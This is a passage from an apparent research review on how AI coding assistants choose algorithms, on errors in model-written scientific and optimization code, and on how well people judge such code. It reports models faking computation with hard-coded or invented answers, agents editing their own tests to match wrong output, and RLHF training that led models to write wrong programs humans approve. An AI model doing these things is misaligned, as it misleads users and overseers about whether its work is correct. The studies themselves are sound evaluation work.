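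Labelling errors add more noise. The software's labels agreed with a check of 100 programs 87% of the time. Narula and colleagues estimate that this adds an error of about five points, but that assumes 35 or 40 runs per cue. With five runs, the same calculation gives 15 points. The stress tests also suggest that some Fibonacci programs were labelled wrongly, and the software may have confused plain recursion with recursion that saves its earlier results. Of 443 programs labelled as plain recursion, 407 calculated the 36th number within a second, which plain recursion is usually too slow to do. Half of the programs labelled as saving results failed the same test, although saving results should make them almost instant.

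The effects of meaningful cues are much better established. Narula and colleagues repeated six combinations of task and cue 20 times each on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and within each combination, each model chose the same algorithm all 20 times. In the tree task, both always used recursion when asked for readable code and Morris traversal, which needs almost no extra memory, when told that memory was scarce. One result differed from the original runs: GPT-4o had used matrix exponentiation in two of five runs under the academic persona, but used the simple loop in all 20 repeats. OpenAI may have updated the model in between. The repeats did not include GPT-5, so the evidence of its failures under the persona still comes from five runs.

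Many of these shifts are what a user would want. An assistant should choose a different algorithm when memory is scarce. Even the personas stated preferences, the professor for proven bounds and the junior developer for simple approaches. The shifts are worrying when the context contains no information about the user's needs, and the evidence is weakest for those cases.

All 11 tasks were short exercises with well-known solutions. To see whether the effect went further, Narula and colleagues tried four tasks from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, on three models. Cues changed the algorithm in five of the 12 combinations of model and task. On one task, Claude used the sieve of Eratosthenes, a fast way to list prime numbers, whenever the prompt asked for speed, and slower trial division whenever it asked for readable code. Both versions passed every test. Companies have since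 replaced all five of the study's main models with newer ones.

### Asking for an algorithm by name

Naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable remedy that Narula and colleagues tested. In 120 runs across three tasks and three models, every program passed the tests, and 118 used the requested algorithm, allowing for differences in terminology. In the other two, GPT-5 used a more common method instead of Morris traversal.

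This is good advice for a programmer who knows the options and wants to stop the assistant from switching between them, but it doesn't help a delivery firm that has never heard of Dijkstra's algorithm. The firm could ask the assistant which algorithm to name, but then the assistant would still be choosing.

The firm can describe its needs. It may know that its map has a million roads, or that an answer is useless after ten seconds. Narula and colleagues ran seven tests that combined a persona and a stated priority that usually led to different algorithms. The result matched the priority's usual algorithm in four tests and the persona's in one. But stating a priority can also do harm. In the website task, asking for low memory left few programs that worked. A user who adds such a request should test the new program as carefully as the old one.

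### A narrow range of methods

Other researchers have kept the prompt the same and counted the algorithms a model produces. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) had models write many programs for each contest problem, kept the correct ones, and used another language model to group those that shared an algorithm. On introductory problems from the contest site AtCoder, 25 correct human programs contained about three different algorithms on average, compared with about two in 25 correct programs from a model.

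A count of two could mean an even split or a single exception, so Lee and colleagues also calculated an effective number of algorithms:

EA = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of programs that use each algorithm. If half use one algorithm and half use another, the effective number is 2. If 24 out of 25 use the same one, it is about 1.2. On the AtCoder problems, the effective number was 2.1 for human programs and 1.2 for programs from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model when the tests were run. Weaker open models solved fewer of the problems but had higher effective numbers, around 1.5 to 1.7.

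The pattern also appears in newer models. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write 50 programs for each of 1,000 contest problems and scored the variety among the correct ones. Human programs scored 14.3. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.8, and pooling the programs of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.7. These scores come from a small model trained to imitate other models' judgments of similarity, so they are not literal counts of algorithms (Lee and colleagues found only two or three per problem), and the gap between people and models is more informative than either number.

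Models also tended to use whichever approach was more popular among human programmers, with a correlation of about 0.7. Because models share this preference, a second assistant's agreement is weaker evidence that a method suits the problem.

Jangra and Muresan got more variety by asking a model for a series of solutions, each different from those before. With this method, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, reached 70% of the human score on problems with enough correct programs to compare. The model could therefore produce more approaches than it normally did.

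When Jangra and Muresan described an approach that a model did not normally take, the share of programs that matched it rose only from 15% to 35%. When Narula and colleagues named an algorithm, 118 out of 120 programs used it. The difference probably reflects the task and the models. Narula and colleagues asked leading commercial models for textbook algorithms on textbook exercises, while Jangra and Muresan gave smaller open models broad descriptions of how to solve contest problems. Naming an algorithm may work less well on less familiar problems, where the choice of method needs the most thought.

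A narrow range is not a fault in itself, because a user who wants one program gains nothing from variety if the model always chooses the best algorithm.

### Whether the choices are good ones

When several algorithms give the right answer, researchers usually judge the choice by speed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes several benchmarks that compare models' programs with fast human ones. On EffiBench, which covered 42 models, the models' programs were generally slower. EffiBench-X showed the same result in six programming languages.

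These benchmarks are less reliable than they look. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four of them, including EffiBench. Each task came with an ordinary solution and one that was meant to be faster. Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on each of 1,538 tasks, and the second was measurably faster on only 6% of them.

They then read 308 of the pairs that showed no difference. In 99, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement. The other 209 had a meaningful improvement, but the test inputs were too small to show it, as in the Fibonacci example. On a benchmark with small inputs, choosing a faster or slower algorithm has little effect on a model's score.

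In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) tested 13 recent models in November 2026 and chose their problems more carefully. From 1,973 problems on the practice site LeetCode, they picked 99 for which some correct human programs ran much slower than others, a sign that the choice of algorithm matters. They added ten tasks that require heavy computation and tested both sets in seven programming languages.

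GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 99.7% of the LeetCode tasks and all of the heavier ones, and no other model's programs were significantly faster. On tasks that both solved, the other models' programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long on LeetCode and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier tasks. The LeetCode gap is small for ordinary use. A recursive Fibonacci program can be millions of times slower than a loop, so an average gap of 1.6 times suggests that current models rarely make mistakes that large on familiar problems.

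Even GPT-6 Astra often missed a faster solution. On LeetCode, its programs took 1.7 times as long on average as the fastest correct program from any of the 13 models for the same problem and language. Part of that gap will come from details of the code rather than the algorithm. Rua and colleagues did not include human programs, so their results don't show whether the best models have now caught up with experts.

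The results may also overstate how well the models choose algorithms. The LeetCode prompt began by describing the model as a competitive-programming assistant. In the Fibonacci task that Narula and colleagues used, a competitive persona raised the use of matrix exponentiation from 0% to 31%. Someone who asks for a program without such an introduction may get a slower algorithm.

### Programs with no real method

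A program can also return an answer without computing it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) asked three inexpensive models to solve 992 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that each have a single numerical answer. They told the models to compute every answer and not to write in a known one, but 38% of the 7,593 programs did not compute the value they returned. Some contained a fixed number, and most of these numbers were invented, since only 5% of those that Adikari and Herath could check matched the published answer.

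GPT-5.4 mini produced a more elaborate fake. For hundreds of puzzles, it used a routine that scrambled the puzzle's number into a long, plausible-looking answer. The routine was never right, but it contained loops and arithmetic, so at a glance it looked like a calculation. GPT-5.4 mini returned an answer to every puzzle, while programs that attempted the calculation were more likely to crash or run out of time. A user who judged the programs by whether they produced a result would have preferred the fakes.

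The test conditions encouraged this behaviour. Adikari and Herath gave the models puzzles in bulk, many of them very hard, and told the models to keep their first attempt without checking it. Requiring a separate file for each program cut the share of GPT-5.4 mini's programs that made no attempt at the calculation from 87% to 42%. The results are weak evidence of how a leading model would handle a careful request, but they suggest that a large batch of unchecked work from a cheap model could contain many programs that only appear to solve their problems.

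### Libraries, tools and existing code

Coding assistants often use libraries, which are collections of code that others have written, and choosing a library often determines the algorithm as well. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they relied heavily on a few popular libraries. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told the models to use a library, but their preferences changed little when the researchers relaxed that instruction.

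The models also tended to choose Python, even when it was unsuitable. Twist and colleagues asked them to start five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the main language in 58% of cases, and no model used Rust, a language designed for fast and safe programs. The researchers also asked the models to rank the best tools for each project, but the rankings poorly predicted what the models then used. A user who asks for advice and then for code should therefore check that the code follows the advice.

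Newer models seem to rely less on ready-made tools. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports how the coding agent Claude Code handled requests such as "add caching" (storing results so that a program need not recompute them). Across 20 kinds of task, the agent wrote its own code in 11% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 21% with the newer Claude Fable 5. For caching, the share rose from 0% to 57%. Amplifying sells similar tests to companies that want assistants to recommend their products, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter.

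Writing a small cache can be a sound decision. In one case, Fable 5 explained that a cache in the program's own memory was enough because the project ran as a single process, and that the user could switch to Redis, an established tool, if the project grew. The user could watch for that growth without understanding how either cache worked. All 16 caches that Fable 5 wrote itself came with a note naming Redis as the replacement.

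The agent picked the same payment service in all 21 cases and the same automated testing service in all 55. But in 13 of the 20 categories, its most common choice changed with the type of software.

The code already in a project can strongly influence a model's choice. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents running four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol. They gave the agents small programming decisions with two acceptable options, such as finding a label with a lookup table or a chain of conditions. In a project with no relevant examples, all four models preferred the same option for each decision, and they chose it in 359 of 360 runs. Their choices were much more consistent than those Narula and colleagues saw in older models, although these decisions were simpler and the prompts contained no irrelevant cues.

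When all the existing code used the other option, the agents switched to it, again in 359 of 360 runs. The prompts in that experiment told them to follow the project's conventions. In four real open-source projects, the prompts gave no guidance on the choice, but the agents still copied the way nearby code handled errors in all 945 working programs that Zhu and colleagues could classify.

The position of an example could matter more than the number of examples. In one test, GPT-6 Sol never followed two examples when they were in one pair of files and always followed them when they were in another. A written rule was more dependable than an example. When agents had a rule that specified which option to use and took priority over existing code, they followed it and produced working code in 59 of 60 runs, compared with 38 of 60 when they had an example of the preferred code but no rule.

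These decisions were about style and structure, and the agents may treat algorithms differently. If they copy algorithms in the same way, an assistant that writes a project from the start would be copying its own earlier choices, and a slow method in the first few files could spread to the rest.

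## Errors in scientific and optimization code written by models

The tasks in the previous section mostly had known answers, so researchers could check a program by running it. People usually write scientific code to find an answer they don't have. An engineer might simulate a bracket under load to learn how far it will bend. If the program returns 2.1 millimetres and the true figure is 3.4, the number won't look wrong. Optimization has the same problem, because a firm that asks for the cheapest delivery plan rarely knows what the cheapest plan costs.

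Engineers have partial checks, but a program can pass all of them and still give the wrong result for the bracket. Engineers can run the program on a simple shape with an exact textbook answer, use a finer grid to see whether the result stabilizes, or confirm that the result obeys physical laws.

### Getting the same simulation right every time

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked 15 models to write programs that use the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces, describes each piece with simple equations, and solves all the equations together. The 17 tasks included simulating thin plates that bend, structures that vibrate, and metal that stays deformed after the load is gone. Each model attempted every task five times and could not run its code. A program passed only if its output matched a reference program's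 on every test input.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate, at 87.1% of attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest, at 32.9%. Some tasks were much harder than others. Fourteen of the 15 models succeeded every time on a task that involved dividing a circle into triangles, but only four of 75 attempts succeeded on one that asked for the formulas behind a specialized triangular element.

Hamdi and colleagues then ran six of the models as coding agents, which could test and revise their code before submitting it. They reported the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds and the chance that all three do. If three out of five attempts at a task are right, any group of three must include a right one, since only two are wrong, so the chance of at least one success is 100%. Only one of the ten possible groups of three contains all three right attempts, so the chance of three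 successes is 10%.

Claude Opus 5, running in a simple agent that the researchers built, had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding all three times. So in about 19% of cases, three attempts would produce both right and wrong programs. An expert who can test all three would keep a right one, but a user who can't tell them apart can safely pick one only if all three are right. Such a user could still compare the results and treat any disagreement as a warning, although three programs can also agree on a wrong answer.

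No combination of model and agent had more than a 78.8% chance of three successes. Being able to run code helped most models, but sometimes it only made an occasional success more likely. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the chance of at least one success rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, while the chance of three stayed at about 38%.

### How wrong programs passed the agents' own tests

In 1,020 runs, the agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues studied how the agents had checked those 249 programs before submitting them. They developed categories by reading some of the runs, then had three language models sort all 249 and a fourth settle disagreements. A run could fall into several categories.

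In 73.1% of the failed runs, the agent's tests left out conditions that mattered. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating structures only on a perfect cube lined up with the axes. The program passed but gave wrong results for a distorted shape.

In 70.3% of cases, the agent relied on generic consistency checks. GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix in its program was symmetric and that the program responded properly when the whole object moved without changing shape. Every correct program passes these checks, but so do many incorrect ones, including the one GLM-5.2 submitted.

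In 28.5% of cases, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate its tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the researchers' five checks. The pet food program described earlier passed its check for the same reason.

Less often, in 12% of the failed runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own incorrect output. In 6%, the agent changed the program after testing and submitted the new version without testing it. In 4.4%, the tests were too lenient to catch serious errors. One of GPT-5.6 Luna's tests allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always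 returned zero would have passed.

These percentages don't show how many failures better tests would have prevented. Hamdi and colleagues did not sort the successful runs, and the agents in those runs may have tested just as narrowly. The sorting also depended partly on judgment, since the first three models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs. Still, an agent's report that all its tests passed is much weaker evidence that the code works than it sounds.

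### A separate tester

If the same agent writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried giving the two jobs to different agents, a coder and a tester. The tester wrote tests from the task description, without seeing the coder's source code or reasoning. It could run the program, keep its tests from one version to the next, and send written feedback. Only the tester could approve the final version.

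With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 97.6%, and the chance of three successes was 88.8%, both the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, the figures were 91.8% and 84.7%. In one of those runs, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly but failed when Astra tested other loads and shapes. Astra later found that sliding the whole edge of the object sideways moved an interior point by the wrong amount. Fable traced this to a mistake in a formula, and its third version was correct.

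Hamdi and colleagues call this trial exploratory. It used one pair of models on the same 17 tasks whose failures had inspired the design. They did not run Astra or Fable alone as an agent, so some of the improvement may come just from being able to run code. The results also do not show which model should do which job. Six of 85 programs failed in one arrangement and ten of 85 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tester had approved all 16 programs that failed.

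The study measures how well models carry out a given method, not how well they choose one, because each task description specified the numerical formulation. For example, one task was to solve for the bending of a thin plate using a named type of element. An engineer who has only a plate and a load would first have to choose the type and number of elements.

### When the model chooses the numerical method

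*Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, notes that experts normally make such decisions. Few studies have left these decisions to a model and checked the result. Most of the evidence comes from simple problems or from models that companies have since replaced.

One such decision arises with equations that describe change over time. Take *y*′ = −1000*y*, whose solution falls almost immediately to zero. An explicit method works out the next value from the current rate of change. With steps of length *h*, the simplest one gives

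*y*(next) = (1 − 1000*h*) × *y*(now)

For *h* = 0.01, the multiplier is −9, so the computed value grows ninefold in magnitude at every step when it should shrink toward zero. An implicit method uses the rate of change at the end of the step, which gives *y*(next) = *y*(now) / (1 + 1000*h*). This divides the value by 11 at each step, so it shrinks toward zero, but on most problems each step takes more work. Mathematicians call an equation stiff if an explicit method would need extremely small steps to stay stable.

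*SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognize stiffness, using equations that look stiff because they contain large numbers. The large terms cancel out, as in 5,000 × (sin²*t* + cos²*t* − 1), which is always zero, so the right choice was always an explicit method. On the trigonometric equations, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 21.7% of the time, rising to 100% when the prompt told it to simplify the equation first and gave a rule of thumb for stiffness. A user would need some knowledge of the subject to write that prompt. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 100% without the extra guidance when it reasoned step by step, as leading models now routinely do. Choosing an implicit method by mistake would also have done little harm, since it usually solves a non-stiff equation correctly, only more slowly.

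*Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery* (2026) tests newer models on equations from biology that really are stiff. The models had to write their own solvers instead of using a ready-made one. Claude Sonnet 5's solver passed 94.0% of the cases and GPT-5.5's passed 70.1%. The scores combine the choice of method with the quality of the code, so they don't show which caused the failures.

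*CodePDE* by Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to write solvers, using any method, for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary over space as well as time, such as heat in a metal plate. For Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, most models usually picked the simplest method, which was to estimate slopes from neighbouring grid points and move forward in time with the explicit method above. Simple methods can work well, and after several rounds of revision, the best programs were more accurate than the researchers' own solvers on four of the five types of equation.

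The fifth type describes a substance that both spreads and reacts. The reaction part has an exact formula. The researchers' solver used that formula and approximated only the spreading, while the models' programs typically approximated both. The researchers' solver had an error of 0.2%. Even the best revised program had an error of 1.7%, which would be hard to spot on a graph.

These results also depended on help that an ordinary user lacks. Li, Marwah and colleagues compared each program's output with a known solution and kept the best program. On the fifth equation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was 43% without that selection and 5% with it. A user who doesn't know the solution can still run another of the researchers' tests, which is to make the grid finer and check whether the results converge. If they don't, something is wrong. For the hardest equations, which describe the flow of a compressible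 gas, 60.5% of programs failed this test. Passing it is weaker evidence, because a program can converge to the solution of the wrong equation.

### When the model chooses the statistics

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) collected 425 tasks in which an agent received a dataset and a hypothesis, chose a statistical test, and decided whether the data supported the hypothesis. Most of the answers came from published research. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached the right conclusion in 92.9% of trials on the easier tasks and 58.3% on the harder ones, which needed specialized methods or contained deliberately damaged data. If the two possible conclusions were equally common, 58.3% is not much better than guessing.

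In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also differed in purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values made the two appear linked. GPT-5.4 identified these values but still fitted a straight line, which they can tilt, and reported a discovery. The code ran correctly and the explanation was fluent, but a test based on ranks, which uses only the order of the values, found no reliable link.

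Of the 213 failures by a small model that Miao and colleagues trained, 65 involved mishandled data and 29 involved choosing the wrong method. They counted an answer as fully correct only if its p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, was close to the published one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 30.5% of trials on the harder tasks. The standard may be too strict, since Miao and colleagues accept that several methods can be defensible for one question.

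In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 coding agents the same dataset and questions. The agents reached different results through defensible choices of method, although their results varied less than those of human analysts. Feedback from AI reviewers barely reduced the spread. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Bertran and colleagues, in which the spread was comparable to that among human teams and 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods. An analysis can therefore pass review even when an equally sound one would reach a different conclusion. Context can also influence the choice of analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs tended to select analyses that supported those beliefs.

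A more basic decision is what to estimate. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk. In one setting, child-welfare workers need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody intervenes. Past records can understate this risk because some families got help. Suppose half the families in a high-risk group would be reported again without help, but only 10% with it, and 90% of them got help. The recorded rate would be 14%. A program trained on all the records would therefore rank this group below a group that never got help and has a true risk of 20%. Under certain assumptions, training only on families who got no help avoids the problem.

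When the prompt gave no hint of this, the older models in the study never dealt with it in the child-welfare setting. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 23% of their programs in that setting, but in only 2% in a healthcare setting. When the prompt explained in plain language how the decisions affected the outcomes and how people would use the predictions, they wrote a suitable program in 448 of 450 cases. A social worker could supply that explanation without knowing any statistics, but might not realize it was needed.

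In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses with no hint, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the records, but the code did not account for this. Most of those responses warned that the program did not predict what would happen without intervention, so a user who read the explanation carefully could have caught the mismatch. Experts may not question such choices either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of decisions about method.

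### Complete optimization projects

*OR-License* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing a model on the whole job. Its 31 tasks come from paid consulting projects, worth $3.68 million in total, in fields such as manufacturing and logistics. An agent received the client's brief and data and could question a simulated client, who supplied facts about the business but no technical advice. The agent had to formulate the problem, choose an algorithm and produce a plan. Wang and colleagues checked whether the plan met all the client's mandatory requirements and compared its cost or profit with the plan the client had accepted from human experts.

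Grok 4.6 did best of the 11 models. Its plans obeyed every rule in 88.39% of runs, and those plans were 97.92% as good as the experts'. If plans that broke a rule are scored as zero, the model's overall score was 0.8839 × 0.9792, or about 87% of the experts' score. Broken rules accounted for roughly 86% of the shortfall.

The other models showed the same pattern. Between 45% and 85% of their plans obeyed the rules, depending on the model, and those that did were on average within about 3% of the experts' plans, and sometimes better. Each average covers only the tasks that the model managed, which may have been the easier ones. The study also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. The results still suggest that agents search for a good plan about as well as experts do, but are less reliable at working out which rules the plan must obey.

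### The right number from the wrong model

Researchers often judge an optimization program by whether its best value matches a reference answer. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Suppose a lease requires a company to open exactly two of its three kiosks, but the assistant writes "at most two". If *a*, *b* and *c* each equal 1 for an open kiosk and 0 for a closed one, the correct rule is *a* + *b* + *c* = 2, but the program uses *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 2.

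| Season | Profit at A, B and C | Best plan with exactly two | Best plan with at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | $500, $400, $300 | A and B, $900 | A and B, $900 |
| Winter | $500, −$100, −$200 | A and B, $400 | A only, $500 |

The faulty program passes a test with the summer figures because it gives the same plan and profit as the correct one. With the winter figures, its plan breaks the lease, and it reports $100 more profit than the correct program. As in the bakery example, a proof that the plan is the best possible would not reveal the mistake.

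Li, Guo and colleagues had experts examine 6,292 formulations and programs from 13 models. The most common faults (1,126 cases) were in the quantities to be decided, such as allowing a fraction of something that comes only in whole units. Another 675 were mismatches between the mathematics and the code, such as a rule in the formulation that was missing from the program. The experts also found 571 faulty rules but only 92 faulty goals. Depending on the model, up to 31.1% of the outputs that matched the reference value still contained a fault. Published accuracy scores based on matching values therefore probably overstate how often models formulate problems correctly.

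Models sometimes leave out rules that nobody thinks to state. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opt-Verifier*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to find the most water that a network of pipes could carry. It left out the rule that the water entering each junction must equal the water leaving it. If a pipe that carries at most 3 units feeds a junction and a pipe that carries 10 leaves it, a program without this rule can report that 10 units arrive, which looks like an unusually good result. The model included the rule when Liu and colleagues asked for the standard formulation of a maximum flow problem, but a user would have needed to know the name of the problem to ask for that.

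Li, Guo and colleagues also built an automatic auditor in which separate agents check the goal, the quantities, the rules and the code. It raised no alarm on 85.3% of correct formulations, compared with 48.3% for a single agent doing the whole job. On the models' real outputs, the auditor had an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the single agent. F1 penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. A user could treat an alarm as a reason to ask an expert, but at that accuracy, the absence of an alarm would not justify relying on an important plan.

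## How well people judge generated code

Automatic checks miss many faults, so the last safeguard is often a person who looks at a program and decides whether to use it. That person can look for bugs, where the code doesn't do what its writer intended, and can also ask whether the method suits the job. The recursive Fibonacci program has no bugs, but it is a bad choice for large numbers. Most experiments have tested whether people can tell right programs from wrong ones, whatever the cause of the error. Several also show how people judge a method.

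### Early studies of Copilot users

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Running the program does little to correct such confidence, because a program with a security hole usually works normally until someone attacks it. Similarly, a badly chosen algorithm can work until the input gets large.

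*Grounded Copilot* by Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) is the early study most directly relevant to method choice. The researchers watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot on tasks such as building a chat program, and found that people used it in two ways.

Barke and colleagues use the term "acceleration" for when programmers already knew what they wanted to write and used Copilot to type it faster. These programmers accepted or rejected suggestions within seconds by looking for familiar names and structures. All four participants who had to generate Fibonacci numbers worked this way, because they already knew an efficient method. This quick check compares the suggestion with the programmer's plan, so it can catch an unexpected method, but it is reliable only if the plan is good. On a different task, one participant immediately rejected a loop because they strongly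 preferred recursion. For Fibonacci numbers, the same preference could have led to the slow program.

When exploring, programmers didn't know how to proceed and let Copilot suggest a library function, a structure or an algorithm. Participants spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating. They checked suggestions more carefully when exploring, often reading the code line by line or looking up functions in the documentation. Documentation explains what a function does, but a programmer without a plan still has to work out whether the task needs it.

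Some participants used Copilot's own output to judge its code. Copilot could show up to ten suggestions side by side, and people took repetition as a sign of confidence. One had never used a particular networking library but accepted the first suggestion because all the others called the same function. But models tend to repeat one algorithm even when several would work, so agreement among ten suggestions may only show that a method is common. Another participant assumed the top suggestion was the best, and a third studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest.

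Knowing the algorithm seemed to matter more than knowing the programming language. A participant who was uncomfortable with Python but understood how to solve the task could still break it into small steps and judge the code for each one. The study's two undergraduates both struggled. One accepted code that opened a file for reading only, and when the program failed to write to the file, spent a long time adding unrelated code. The other made less progress than anyone else on the same task and admitted relying on Copilot too much. Two students are too few to show how beginners do in general, but the file error is an example of how someone can see that a program has failed without being able to tell which part is wrong.

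Experience doesn't prevent false starts. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of seven students and seven professionals working on their own or open-source projects. Participants later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of the actions that involved a language model, a higher share than for their other actions. Zhou and colleagues also classified 48.8% of all actions as biased, but they used a list of 90 biases, so that figure depends heavily on how broadly they applied the list.

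### Ten students and ten minutes per program

None of these observations gives an error rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed measurement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the model may learn to produce wrong answers that people approve.

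Wen and colleagues tested this on contest-style programming problems with Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model. In a pilot study of how people judge programs, participants wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program. These tests were simple and avoided difficult inputs such as very large numbers. As a stand-in for human approval, the researchers then trained the model with a reward whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. They checked whether a program was really correct with all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

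Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. They did not know which version of the model had written each program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
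| Share of wrong programs that judges approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The second row is the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 18.3 percentage points. The share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 points overall, although the model had barely improved at solving the problems. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But they used almost all of the ten minutes in both cases, and might have done better with more time.

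Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Suppose that judges approve 60% of correct programs. Their approval doubles the odds that a program is correct if they also approve 30% of wrong ones, but multiplies the odds by only 1.25 if they approve 48% of wrong ones. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, approval would raise a user's confidence to about 95% in the first case and about 92% in the second.

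The students' own tests explain much of their failure to catch wrong programs. Before the training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on tests instead.

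The students' verdicts also correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). The verdicts of two students judging the same program had a correlation of 0.63, so the two easiest tests predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did.

Tests this simple would miss a slow algorithm, as with the Fibonacci programs. Wen and colleagues also counted a program as wrong if it failed any test, so their figures don't show how often the students missed a bad algorithm as opposed to a coding mistake. Nor did they compare judges of different ability. A professional given an hour might do much better than these students, but many users of coding assistants have less experience than the students did.

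### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the study's training may have caused much of the effect it reported. They had planned to build on the study but found problems when they examined its code.

The most serious problems affected a second task in the study, in which a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A separate model scored the arguments without seeing the story. The training could therefore reward persuasive arguments, with no good way to favor correct ones.

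Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran one version of this task, in which the scoring model had learned from general human preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original study had stayed near 50%.

They then put the problems with missing text back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text probably explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly. But the warning sign in the original run, a score that rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The newer model or the added reasoning may have removed it, so this result doesn't support attributing that pattern entirely to the missing text, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do.

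On the programming task, the software cut off 30% to 35% of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). The limit may have pushed the model toward dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human judging on either task. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

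Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The original paper mentioned neither the cuts nor the withheld story. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim that the training misled people unintentionally, but accept that what counts as intentional is debatable.

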